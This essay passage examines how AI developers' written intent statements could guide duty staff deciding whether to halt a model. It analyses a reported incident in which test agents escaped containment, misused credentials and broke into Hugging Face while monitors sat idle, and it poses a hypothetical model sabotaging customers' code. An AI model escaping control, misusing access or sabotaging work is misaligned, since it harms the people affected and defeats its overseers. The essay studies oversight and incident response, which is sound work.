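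Stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in, though. After the July rebuild, agents got back online within a day, so those in the next test would probably have escaped too unless the halt had led to a proper investigation. On-call staff also presumably dismiss many alerts that really are harmless, and without knowing how many, an outsider cannot tell whether the June advice was careless or a reasonable call that turned out badly.

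The 30-minute rule would probably have been enough on June 27 if the alert counted as severe. Responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have shown that the alert was false. For staff answering a page, a rule like this is better than a statement of what leaders want because it leaves less to interpret.

The team that noticed odd behaviour in May, by contrast, would have had no 30-minute deadline, because nobody had paged it as far as OpenAI's accounts show. If its members had known that leaders cared more about containment than finishing a training run, they might have pressed the matter. But they may have reported it promptly to someone who did nothing, in which case the guidance should have gone to that person.

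OpenAI has been inconsistent about how serious these early failures were. In its technical report, it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objected that the company had not written "should", but OpenAI's summary, published the same day, did use that word. "Should" is more convincing, at least for a sighting six weeks before the break-in.

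The restart on July 7 was a different kind of mistake, because leaders were already in charge of the response. They fixed the weakness they knew about and resumed testing. If they had agreed beforehand to keep tests off until someone could explain what the agents were doing, they would have had to investigate further, and two groups of colleagues could have told them about the message board.

After July 8, the main failure was that OpenAI did not realise for eleven days that its agents had escaped containment. The company already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It has since worked out that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, and no intent statement could have substituted for that monitoring.

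On July 19 the tools were probably the larger problem. The alert was for unusual credential use, and responders had to work out that ExploitGym was the source. OpenAI is now building a way to find and halt every test of a given kind, which suggests responders lacked a good one in July. A pause within 30 minutes would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. It would not have affected the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

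There is also no sign that reluctance to admit fault delayed the warning to Hugging Face, which OpenAI sent the day it discovered the connection. However, executives were receiving regular reports during the response, so the prompt warning is weak evidence of what two engineers would do alone at night.

### Whether leaders were out of reach

OpenAI's accounts do not mention anyone trying and failing to reach a leader. The dates leave some room for doubt, because June 27 was a Saturday and July 5, July 19 and September 20 were Sundays, when leaders may be harder to reach. A company would also have little reason to disclose that an executive had missed a call, and METR's study did not cover the staff response. Still, on the available evidence, these incidents do not support the premise that staff will face decisions before they can reach anyone with the authority to make them.

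On July 5, leaders were available, but what their staff had seen had not reached them. A statement of what leaders want does not fix that by itself, although it could specify what staff should report to them immediately.

The incidents better support a more modest use of intent statements, guiding people who could ask for a decision but don't think to. The on-call staff on June 27 could presumably have found someone senior and asked whether to stop the run, but they seem to have thought the question was too minor to ask.

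## How well people act on written intent

As far as OpenAI's accounts show, the on-call staff on June 27 had no intent statement to consult, so the incident can't be used to tell whether reading one would have changed their advice. Other fields offer better evidence. Army officers have worked from written intent for decades, and relatives and doctors work from living wills, in which patients state in advance what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak. Researchers in both fields have compared what the writer wanted with what the readers chose, and found that the readers often chose something else.

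### An experiment in four battalions

Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army officer who taught at West Point, published the most direct test in 2000. He recruited four active-duty battalions, two of them armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write the battalion's own order, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had another week to write their orders and brief them back. They believed it was an ordinary planning exercise.

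Shattuck then gave every company commander two surprise situation reports. In one, the company could no longer carry out its assigned mission but could still help achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the company had finished its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases the battalion commander's statement contained enough information to guide the choice. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company to do, then judged whether the company commanders' answers matched.

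The 16 company commanders made 32 decisions between them, and the battalion commanders accepted 17. Shattuck discounted six of the 17 after reviewing recordings of the officers' reasoning. In three, the officer had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In the other three, the officer had chosen something substantially different, and the battalion commander had accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines".

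| What counts as a success | Decisions out of 32 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the battalion commander accepted | 17 | 53% | 36% to 69% |
| Accepted answers, minus the three lucky ones | 14 | 44% | 28% to 61% |
| Accepted answers, minus the three lucky and three loose ones | 11 | 34% | 20% to 52% |

The intervals are too narrow because they treat the 32 decisions as independent. Each officer made two of them, and the four officers in each battalion worked from the same text. Shattuck in effect tested only four intent statements, and one bad statement could have lowered the total.

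Shattuck's strictest count gives 34%. Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence researcher, questioned this way of scoring in a chapter of *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008). Shattuck had apparently checked whether subordinates picked the commander's own plan, but a different plan might still have been within the commander's intent. Stewart's standard is the better one for an AI company. Executives who cannot be reached need engineers to make a decision they would accept, even if it isn't the one they would have made. The fairest figure by that standard is 44%, which may be too low because some of the 15 rejected answers could also have been within the commander's intent. Engineers might do worse, though, because these officers had just spent a week working with the text, and two engineers on a night shift may not have read theirs for months.

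The experiment also had no comparison group, because all 16 officers had a statement. The results show that written intent often fails to convey what leaders want, but not whether it is better than nothing. A developer could find out quite cheaply by giving the same invented incidents to duty staff with and without a statement, then comparing their answers with the leaders'. The test would need about 95 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 34% to 54%.

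The closest thing to the missing comparison is an experiment by Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*. They put 237 undergraduates into three-person teams in a simple tank simulation and varied the briefings they got from a leader. The briefings affected the teams' shared understanding of the task, which in turn improved their communication and performance. Shared understanding also predicted performance more strongly in novel conditions than in routine ones, which is encouraging because an AI crisis will probably be novel. But these were students briefed for a game, so the findings may not apply to people acting on a paragraph that a chief executive approved a year earlier.

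### What the successful officers did differently

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's procedures and to the intent statement, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful commanders generally did not refer to the statement. This doesn't prove that checking it helped, because careful officers may be more likely both to check the statement and to decide well. But a statement can only help if people read it, and a developer could easily include its own in the alert that pages the engineer.

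Some officers failed for other reasons. A few could not tolerate the uncertainty and waited for more information before acting. Others stuck to their assigned mission even when a major event nearby put the battalion's larger goal at risk. One planned a move the company had no time to complete, which would have exposed its flank.

Battalion and company commanders also sometimes disagreed about what standard terms such as "delay" meant. AI staff could easily have the same trouble with "contain", which might mean stopping the model, cutting its network access or just blocking new jobs. An intent statement can't make up for poor technical knowledge, but its writers can define their terms and make clear that staff should not wait for certainty.

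Shattuck found no clear link between success and how long the officers had worked for their battalion commander, which ranged from one week to 21 months. With only 16 officers, he could have missed a weak or moderate effect.

Closeness to the commander did seem to matter in a multinational planning exercise that Stewart also reviewed. More than 100 staff in several countries judged whether short statements matched the commander's intent. In one analysis, they were right 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Teams closer to the commander in the organisation scored higher, mainly because they were better at recognising what the commander did *not* want. Participants in non-English-speaking countries scored lower but were just as confident.

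The night shift at an AI developer is about as far removed from the chief executive as anyone there. If the same pattern holds, its members will roughly know what the leaders want but misjudge what the leaders would refuse to accept. Military authors seldom write down the outcomes they want to avoid. The psychologist Gary Klein found that only five of 35 U.S. Army intent statements included them, and Australian officers rated them the least important of eight possible features. Leaving them out is probably a mistake when readers rarely meet the author.

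Agreement among subordinates is weak evidence that they have understood their superior's intent. In one scenario of an Australian Army experiment, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another about how to respond, but not with their superior. Two engineers responding to an AI crisis could likewise agree on what an intent statement requires and both be wrong.

### Length, and practice in reading

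Klein also collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Most would fit the Army's advice to keep statements to a brief paragraph, though the longest would not. Klein's count cannot show whether officers act better on short statements.

One brigade commander, who took pride in writing clear intent statements, wrote a long one before a training exercise, most of it instructions for each unit. When a battalion commander asked what his unit's mission was, the brigade commander lost patience and named one task, explaining that another force could not get through unless the battalion got it right. Shattuck thought this outburst arguably stated his intent more clearly than the written version. A company could start drafting its statement by asking the chief executive to say in two sentences what the engineers should protect, and writing down the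 answer.

According to Shattuck, army schools taught officers to write intent statements but gave them almost no practice in interpreting other people's. In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (2014), Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani tested a pocket-sized folding card meant to help with this. The leader uses it to describe a scenario, ask subordinates "what if" questions, and discuss why their answers do or don't fit the leader's intent. The scenarios need not involve combat. In one, a soldier has seen a comrade's wife flirting in a bar and asks the leader what to do.

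In the field test, 166 soldiers in 49 teams discussed at least two scenarios for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, subordinates' questionnaire answers were closer to their leader's, and the teams were more cohesive. About 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

These results are promising but weak. The study had no control group, so an hour's conversation about anything, or answering the questions twice, might have had a similar effect. Some of the leaders were captains chosen at random for the session, with no established intent for anyone to learn. Orvis and colleagues measured agreement on a questionnaire, not decisions in a crisis.

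### What relatives and doctors do with a living will

Medical researchers have studied the same problem with many more people. In a typical study, patients say which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses, and a surrogate, the person who would decide for them, separately predicts their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The review found that surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases, according to *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022).

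*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested whether living wills help surrogates predict which treatments a patient would want. The study involved 401 patients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. Some surrogates made their predictions without a document. Others first read a living will that either listed the patient's choices in specific scenarios or described the patient's values, and some of these also discussed it with the patient. Neither kind of living will made surrogates significantly more accurate for any illness or treatment, with or without a discussion.

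This trial counts heavily against the premise that a text agreed in advance improves the guess, because it had the randomised comparison group that Shattuck's experiment lacked. Among pairs where the patient had no earlier living will, discussing the document also made surrogates feel they understood the patient better. An intent statement that had the same effect on duty staff would make them more confident in guesses that were no better than before.

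The results were more encouraging for people who did not know the document's author. *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions of elderly outpatients' treatment preferences* (Coppola et al., 2001) compared the patients' own doctors with hospital emergency and critical-care doctors who had never met them. Neither kind of living will helped the patients' own doctors predict their preferences more accurately. The hospital doctors were the least accurate without a document, but a living will that listed specific choices significantly improved their accuracy in some scenarios.

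Engineers on a night shift are probably more like those hospital doctors than like a patient's husband or wife. Most will barely have spoken to the chief executive, so they have more to learn from a text. But the hospital doctors benefited from concrete cases, so a company should attach a few worked examples to its statement of purpose. The evidence for this is thin, since only 17 hospital doctors took part and they improved only in some scenarios.

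More recent trials have tested longer, guided conversations. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (Song, Manatunga and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. Trained clinic staff led about half of the pairs through a structured conversation that typically lasted an hour, while the rest received the usual written information. Two weeks later, 61% of the pairs who had the conversation agreed on the goals of care, compared with 50% of the others. Some of this gain may have come from patients making up their minds, because a pair who both answered "I am not sure" counted as disagreeing. In the smaller trial by Martins and colleagues, with 58 pairs, agreement improved on eight of 12 questions after a doctor-led discussion and on three of 12 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

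People can know someone's wishes and still not carry them out. In *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, a Swiss trial with 115 patients, surrogates or doctors knew the patient's wishes in 62% of cases after guided planning, compared with 30% in the control group. Yet the patients' wishes were no more likely to be fulfilled, except for wishes about where to spend their last days. Similarly, engineers may know what their leaders want but have no power to halt anything.

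High scores can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports that surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices about imagined strokes 76.5% of the time, but that agreement was poor after allowing for chance. In one scenario, surrogates were 96% accurate because almost everyone preferred a clot-dissolving drug to no treatment. Likewise, duty staff would do well if tested on whether the chief executive wants agents inside a hospital supplier's servers. A useful test would cover cases where sensible people disagree, such as whether to destroy evidence to stop an attack ten minutes sooner.

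Readers also bring their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Differences in attitudes to risk might explain some of their errors. A cautious engineer and a bold one could read "serious harm" differently, even if both tried to do what the leaders wanted.

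Practice with feedback seems to help. Druley and Ditto found in *Physicians' Predictions of Elderly Outpatients' Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment* that doctors predicted preferences more accurately as they interviewed more patients and learned directly whether they had been right. A rehearsal could give duty staff similar feedback.

### Whether the author still means it

Even a reader who understands a living will perfectly may be following wishes that the patient no longer has. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their wishes. Broad goals, such as living longer or avoiding pain, were no more stable than choices about particular treatments. This is a problem for intent statements, which rely on purposes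 lasting longer than plans.

The review probably makes wishes look less stable than they are. It counted a patient's wishes as unstable after a single change, even if the patient later changed back, so studies with more frequent follow-ups had more chances to find a change. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that at least 80% gave consistent ratings to each of five priorities, including comfort and independence, but only 61% were consistent about the importance of extending life.

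One possible reason is that almost everyone wants comfort and independence, but living longer may mean giving up some of either. The leaders of an AI company may be similar. They will probably always want to prevent harm to outsiders, but their willingness to lose a flagship training run could change with the company's finances. Anthropic's retreat from promising to pause to promising to "strongly consider" pausing was a change in its willingness to accept that kind of loss.

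### How far the comparison with AI staff holds

A patient's surrogate and an engineer on shift both have to act for someone they cannot consult, in a situation that person only partly foresaw. Both may overestimate how well they understand that person's wishes. But the two cases differ in important ways, some of which favour the engineer.

A living will reports a patient's private wish, and a surrogate who misreads that wish has failed, because there is no other standard to judge the decision by. When a company's leaders sign a statement, they can also set the standard. If the chief executive has signed the words "we accept losing the run", engineers who halt the run have done the right thing, even if the chief executive would have hesitated at the time. The engineers then have less need to predict exactly how the leaders would react, provided that the leaders honour what they signed.

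The medical trials also treated all wrong predictions alike, whereas some of a company's mistakes can do far more harm than others. Halting a test for six hours without good reason usually does much less harm than leaving escaped agents running. A statement could therefore be worth having even if it only made staff more willing to halt when in doubt, and no better at guessing what leaders wanted. This argument is weaker for a model that essential services depend on.

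In other ways the engineers are worse off. Families are predicting the wishes of one patient, but a company's leaders may want different things, so there may be no single wish to predict. Families also often have hours or days to decide, and they don't risk their jobs by choosing wrongly. Most AI staff have never practised acting on intent or anything similar, and even Shattuck's officers, who had a shared vocabulary and a profession that expected them to do it, matched the intent only about half the time at best.

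The company has one advantage over a surrogate at a bedside: its leaders can still answer questions. Before a crisis, it can give the same hard cases to the chief executive and the night-shift staff, and rewrite the statement wherever their answers differ.

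## Purpose: ranking safety against commercial and national aims

One hard case to put to a chief executive is an expensive halt. Suppose a developer sells a coding model to thousands of businesses. Late on a Saturday, a monitor flags signs that the model has been inserting a hidden weakness into customers' software. The engineer on shift looks at a few examples and can't tell whether they are sabotage or ordinary bugs. Taking the model offline would stop any further damage, but it would cost millions of dollars in refunds and lost sales, and customers would lose a tool they depend on.

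If the company's stated purpose is to "safely build beneficial AI", an engineer can cite "safely" to argue for halting and a colleague can cite "beneficial" to argue for continuing, because the phrase does not rank the two. It also does not mention money, which is probably what both people are worried about.

OpenAI's mission would not help staff weigh safety against revenue. OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from it, as The Week reported in *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission in nine annual tax filings, ending with the removal of every reference to safety. Keeping the word would not have settled much, since nobody had said how much revenue OpenAI should give up for safety. But staff who notice the removal may conclude that leaders now give safety less weight.

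An intent statement could give safety strict priority over commercial and national aims, specify how much money a given gain in safety is worth, or leave the ranking vague on purpose.

### Strict priority

The rule "Safety comes before revenue, always" is easy to remember under pressure, requires no estimates from staff, and is hard for a persuasive sales director to argue with. It also corrects for a natural bias against halting, because the cost of a halt is certain and immediate while the harm is only possible. Some executives would add that safety pays for itself. After the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, an industry speaker quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* said that putting safety first could be the most prudent decision a company's management ever made, and would be good for morale, productivity and profits. That may be true over ten years, but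 the company still loses money when it halts.

Taken literally, though, strict priority requires a halt whenever the risk is above zero, and the risk from a capable model is never zero. Staff would have to take the service down for every alert. They know their leaders don't want that, so they would probably ignore the sentence. If they did obey it, customers would suffer from the outages, and engineers would soon look for ways to make the monitors raise fewer alerts.

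A company can make strict priority for safety workable by defining how much danger triggers it. Setting that threshold means weighing safety against other aims, and the company may as well do this openly.

### The arithmetic of a halt

Let C be the cost of a halt, L the harm if the danger is real, e the share of that harm a halt would avert, and p the probability that the danger is real. If staff do nothing, the expected loss is pL. If they halt, it is C + p(1 − e)L, because they pay for the halt and still suffer whatever harm it comes too late to prevent. Halting is cheaper when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

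p > C / (eL)

Suppose, with invented figures, that halting the coding model costs $20 million, that sabotaged software would cause $10 billion in harm, and that a halt would avert half of that harm. The threshold is then $20 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.4%, so the engineer should halt if there is more than a one in 250 chance that the sabotage is real.

The answer changes a lot with the inputs, which are all invented here too:

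| Case | C | L | e | Halt when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Brief pause to investigate | $1 million | $10 billion | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Most of the damage already done | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.05 | 4% |
| Hospitals depend on the model | $500 million | $10 billion | 0.5 | 10% |
| Much smaller harm | $20 million | $100 million | 0.5 | 40% |

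If a company halts whenever the probability of disaster reaches 0.4%, nearly all its halts will be false alarms. Out of 250 alerts that each carry a 0.4% probability, about 249 will be harmless. Halting for all of them costs $5 billion, which is what the company saves by averting half of one $10 billion disaster. A company that follows the formula will therefore look foolish almost every time it halts, and leaders who don't expect this will start reprimanding people for halting as instructed.

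Giving safety strict priority can cost more than the harm it averts. Using the same figures, if the chance of real danger is only one in 10,000, halting costs $20 million and averts $500,000 of expected harm.

An engineer can't be expected to use the formula during an incident, because nobody can tell a 0.4% risk from a 4% risk by looking at a few lines of suspicious code, and L is at best a guess. The formula also treats one $10 billion disaster as no worse than a thousand $10 million ones. Most people would disagree if the larger disaster killed thousands of people or could not be undone, and the threshold should be lower for such harms.

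Leaders can do the arithmetic themselves and give staff the result in words. Staff can use a statement such as "We would rather halt two hundred times for nothing than miss one real case" without calculating anything, and it is close to the 249 to one implied by a 0.4% threshold. The best argument for stating a rate is that the engineer learns in advance that leaders expect false alarms and have agreed to accept them. Company lawyers may object that the rate will sound callous in court if someone is hurt just below the threshold. They would object much more to a price in dollars per life, which a ratio of false alarms to missed cases avoids.

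### Fear of blame

An engineer who worries about being blamed for the $20 million will not halt at 0.4%. If the fear makes the cost feel ten times larger, the engineer's threshold for halting rises to 4%.

The problem may be worse than that, because the engineer personally bears neither C nor L, but faces blame for a needless halt (b) or for a disaster (d). If nobody blames an engineer for halting when the danger is real, the expected blame is (1 − p)b for halting and pd for carrying on. A purely self-interested engineer therefore halts only when p exceeds b / (b + d). If being blamed for a disaster would be four times as bad as being blamed for a false alarm, that threshold is 20%, fifty times the company's. The size of the harm affects it only insofar as a bigger disaster brings more blame.

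Few engineers are that selfish, but they can face pressure to put cost ahead of safety. SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian research institute's study of how working conditions contribute to accidents, quotes a manager at BP's Texas City refinery who had gone more than $20 million over budget on work the manager thought critical to safety. The manager wrote, "I'll probably ultimately get fired over some of the cost issues." Hours later, in March 2005, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180.

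BP's leaders had made their priorities clear to staff there. A strategy document quoted in the same study committed the refinery to "continuously and aggressively drive costs out of the system", and to do it faster than other refiners. The manager approved the safety work anyway, but a company shouldn't depend on having someone on duty who is willing to resist that pressure.

A promise not to punish needless halts would help, but it has to remove nearly all the blame for a false alarm. Cutting that blame to a quarter of its current level would lower the self-interested engineer's threshold from 20% to about 6%, still far above 0.4%. The threshold would reach 0.4% only if blame for a disaster were 249 times as great as blame for a false alarm.

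Companies have the same bias on a larger scale, since much of the harm falls on outsiders. A developer that expects to pay for only $1 billion of the $10 billion would halt at 4% if it counted only its own losses. Leaders therefore need to decide whose losses count before they set a rate, because a statement that counts only the company's losses will leave the company too reluctant to halt.

### Deliberate vagueness

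Leaders may have good reasons to avoid ranking their aims. A chief executive who wants to reach the market first and a head of safety who would accept a year's delay can both sign "we develop AI responsibly", but they might never agree on anything more specific. Insisting on a ranking could leave the company with no statement, or with one that half its leaders disown the first time it costs them money. A vague statement is also less likely to go out of date, gives an intruder less to exploit, and leaves room for judgement when something unforeseen happens.

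A mission can reasonably be vague about how safety ranks against other aims, because executives who disagree about a launch can argue until they find something both can accept. A duty engineer working at night can't join that argument, so vagueness is a poor choice in an intent statement. It leaves the engineer to resolve a disagreement that the leaders avoided.

People who can't agree on a principle can often agree on specific cases. Divided leaders could therefore leave "responsibly" undefined and still agree in writing to lose a weekend's revenue if the coding model may be sabotaging customers. If they can't agree even on that, it is better to find out before an incident.

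### Why the linked platforms kept pumping

Piper Alpha is the best-documented case of a manager who could have halted a profitable operation and didn't. The platform, which Occidental ran in the North Sea, exploded at about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988. Two neighbouring platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, kept sending oil into an export line they shared with it. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, some of that oil flowed back onto the burning platform because a valve there had apparently not closed tightly. At about 10:20 p.m. the fire burst a high-pressure gas line from Tartan. The disaster killed 167 people.

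Claymore's manager had the authority to stop pumping, contrary to the common retelling in which the managers watched the fire but lacked permission to act. SINTEF's reconstruction, which draws on Lord Cullen's public inquiry, notes that Occidental's emergency manual let Claymore's manager shut down on their own initiative. The manager knew this, and testified that it was up to them to decide when to shut down and that their subordinates could have done it too. What Tartan's manager believed is uncertain. Some retellings say the manager was waiting for permission from shore, but SINTEF concentrates on Claymore, and the evidence on Tartan is thinner.

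Claymore's operations superintendent first asked to shut the main oil line at about 10:15, when staff already knew that Piper Alpha had stopped its own production. The manager saw that pipeline pressure was steady and kept the line open. The superintendent asked again at about 10:20 and 10:30. The manager still thought Piper Alpha's fire pumps could control the blaze, but they never started.

The telephone system had failed, and Occidental's emergency centre could not be reached by satellite until some time between 10:38 and 10:55. Claymore did not begin to shut down until about 11 p.m. Its manager testified to making the decision alone, but a senior manager on shore testified to ordering it. Cullen accepted the second account and concluded that Claymore's manager had not wanted to take responsibility for stopping production.

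Money probably played some part. Rhona Flin, a psychologist who has studied offshore managers since the 1980s, described "a very strong production culture" on Piper Alpha in Newswise's *Oil platform managers competence is key to containing damage during crises*. A platform can take days to return to full production after a shutdown. Even at 11 p.m., Claymore's crew chose a gradual ten-minute shutdown over an immediate emergency one, to avoid trouble with the compressors.

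But Flin also thought the managers had not fully grasped how bad the fire was, and this may explain more. In the formula's terms, Claymore's manager seems to have put p close to zero, and someone who does that will keep pumping whatever the exchange rate. The manual encouraged this mistake by assuming that a platform in trouble would ask the others to shut down. The manager said Claymore would have shut down if Piper Alpha had asked, but the first explosion had wrecked Piper Alpha's control room. A serious incident on Piper Alpha in 1984 also influenced the decision, because its manager had not asked Claymore to stop then.

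A statement from Occidental's leaders, such as "we accept lost production whenever a linked platform is on fire", might have helped the superintendent more than the manager, because the superintendent had asked three times and could have cited it. Cullen's remedies were more specific. He recommended that operators have a procedure for stopping production when a connected platform is in an emergency, and he thought regular drills would have prevented much of the delay and indecision on Claymore and Tartan. The procedure and the drills would probably both have done more good than a general statement of purpose.

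It is also uncertain how much an earlier halt would have achieved. Cullen thought the gas line would probably have lasted longer if the other platforms had stopped their oil before 10:20, but was less sure about the effect of stopping later. The superintendent's first request came only about five minutes before 10:20. e was falling fast while the manager waited for better information, and the same could happen while an engineer spends half an hour working out whether a model is sabotaging code.

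### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

OpenAI's leaders had worked for years under a mission that each of them could read differently, until a dispute over the chief executive, Sam Altman, forced them to choose between those readings. In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled the company and had a legal duty to put the mission ahead of any investor. When the board dismissed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

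More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. According to the letter, the board had told the company's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The employees thought the board was undermining the mission. Altman returned and most of the board left.

Both positions are reasonable readings of OpenAI's mission that AI should benefit humanity. A company whose board can't trust its chief executive may be worse for humanity than no company. But if OpenAI has to lead the field for humanity to benefit, destroying the company would defeat the mission. The directors had put the mission above money, as their duty required, but this did not settle which reading they should believe.

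A law firm's review in 2024 found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development, led to the dismissal. Former directors later testified that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026). The crisis was therefore not simply a fight between safety and profit. The dispute over the mission was mostly about what to do after the dismissal, when the board had to decide how much damage to accept.

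The same Fortune article discusses what some scholars call the "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice-cream maker whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. The risk is that such directors hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. OpenAI came close to this in 2023. If its staff had left, much of its expertise would have moved to Microsoft, which had no charitable mission.

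The board had the legal authority to make its decision and still lost, because staff and investors could make that decision unworkable. An engineer who halted a flagship service, citing a sentence about humanity in an intent statement, would have far less power than the board did. That sentence therefore has to describe a loss that the people who run and fund the company will tolerate.

### What the companies' legal purposes require

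In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft owns about 27%. According to Delaware News (2025), the Foundation still has control because it alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

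The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions before they agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Under one unusually strict condition, the directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to put this rule in its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, called it the most important of the 20 concessions the two officials won. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can also order changes, which could include halting a release.

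This rule reduces C in the halt calculation. Suppose $15 million of the $20 million is lost revenue and the other $5 million is harm to customers who lose the service. If directors ignore the revenue, the threshold falls from 0.4% to 0.1%. The customers' losses still count because the mission is to benefit people.

Directors could still consider revenue, however, by arguing that OpenAI needs money to build the AI that will benefit humanity, so a large loss would harm the mission as well as the shareholders. Some of the employees who wanted Altman back in 2023 presumably believed something similar. The rule is useful because it forbids directors to protect investors for the investors' sake, but it doesn't specify how to rank safety against speed within the mission.

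Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has not published an equivalent rule. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of advanced AI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Delaware law also requires them to consider people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and it gives directors wide discretion as long as they are informed and have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so a hospital harmed by the company could not sue under this duty.

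| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty on safety issues | Consider only the mission | Balance shareholders, affected people and the public benefit |
| Does lost revenue count? | Not for the shareholders' sake | Yes |
| Closest form of purpose | Strict priority for the mission | Weighing without a stated rate |

The directors of either OpenAI or Anthropic could probably approve a statement that accepts losing $20 million to prevent a possible $10 billion harm. OpenAI's directors must disregard the shareholders' loss anyway, and Anthropic's could easily defend the choice as a reasonable balance, partly because a disaster would hurt shareholders too. Duties to investors are therefore a weak excuse for keeping an intent statement vague. But these duties bind directors, and an engineer handling a crisis on a Saturday night can't be expected to work out what they mean from a certificate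 of incorporation.

### Clauses about competitors

Developers also weigh safety against what their rivals are doing. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore won't commit on its own to everything it thinks the industry should do. An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations:

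- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

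"Highly capable" here means, roughly, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published conditions under which a rival's actions could lead them to change their own safety requirements. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the adjustment and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's.

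In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The clause still has some standing because the Delaware conditions require the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission, but OpenAI seems unlikely to decide that a rival qualifies.

GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's change at first but later came to support it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought an honest policy was better than a promise it would break. They also said the old version gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. A strict intent statement could have the same effect on duty staff, who might avoid calling something an incident if that label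 alone forced them to shut down a service.

The argument about rivals is strongest for pauses of months, because a developer that stops for half a year may lose its lead, its customers and some of its influence over how others behave. A six-hour halt carries almost none of that risk. OpenAI still seems competitive even after its two-week pause in reinforcement learning last summer. Rivals matter a little more if repeated outages drive customers away, but this is ordinary commercial damage and belongs in C with the refunds.

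Staff who hear their leaders say that falling behind would be dangerous for the world could easily conclude that stopping a run at night is dangerous too. They can't check this, because nobody on shift knows how good a competitor's unreleased model is or how well it is protected. An intent statement could include the following instruction: "Do not delay a halt because of what our competitors may be doing. We will consider that in the morning."

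### When the rival is another country

Governments face the same conflict with higher stakes on both sides. The American AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and an official who has adopted that goal might hesitate to order a leading American developer to stop. A Chinese official who has heard for years that AI is central to national strength might also hesitate to stop a Chinese developer. Each could believe the other country would carry on.

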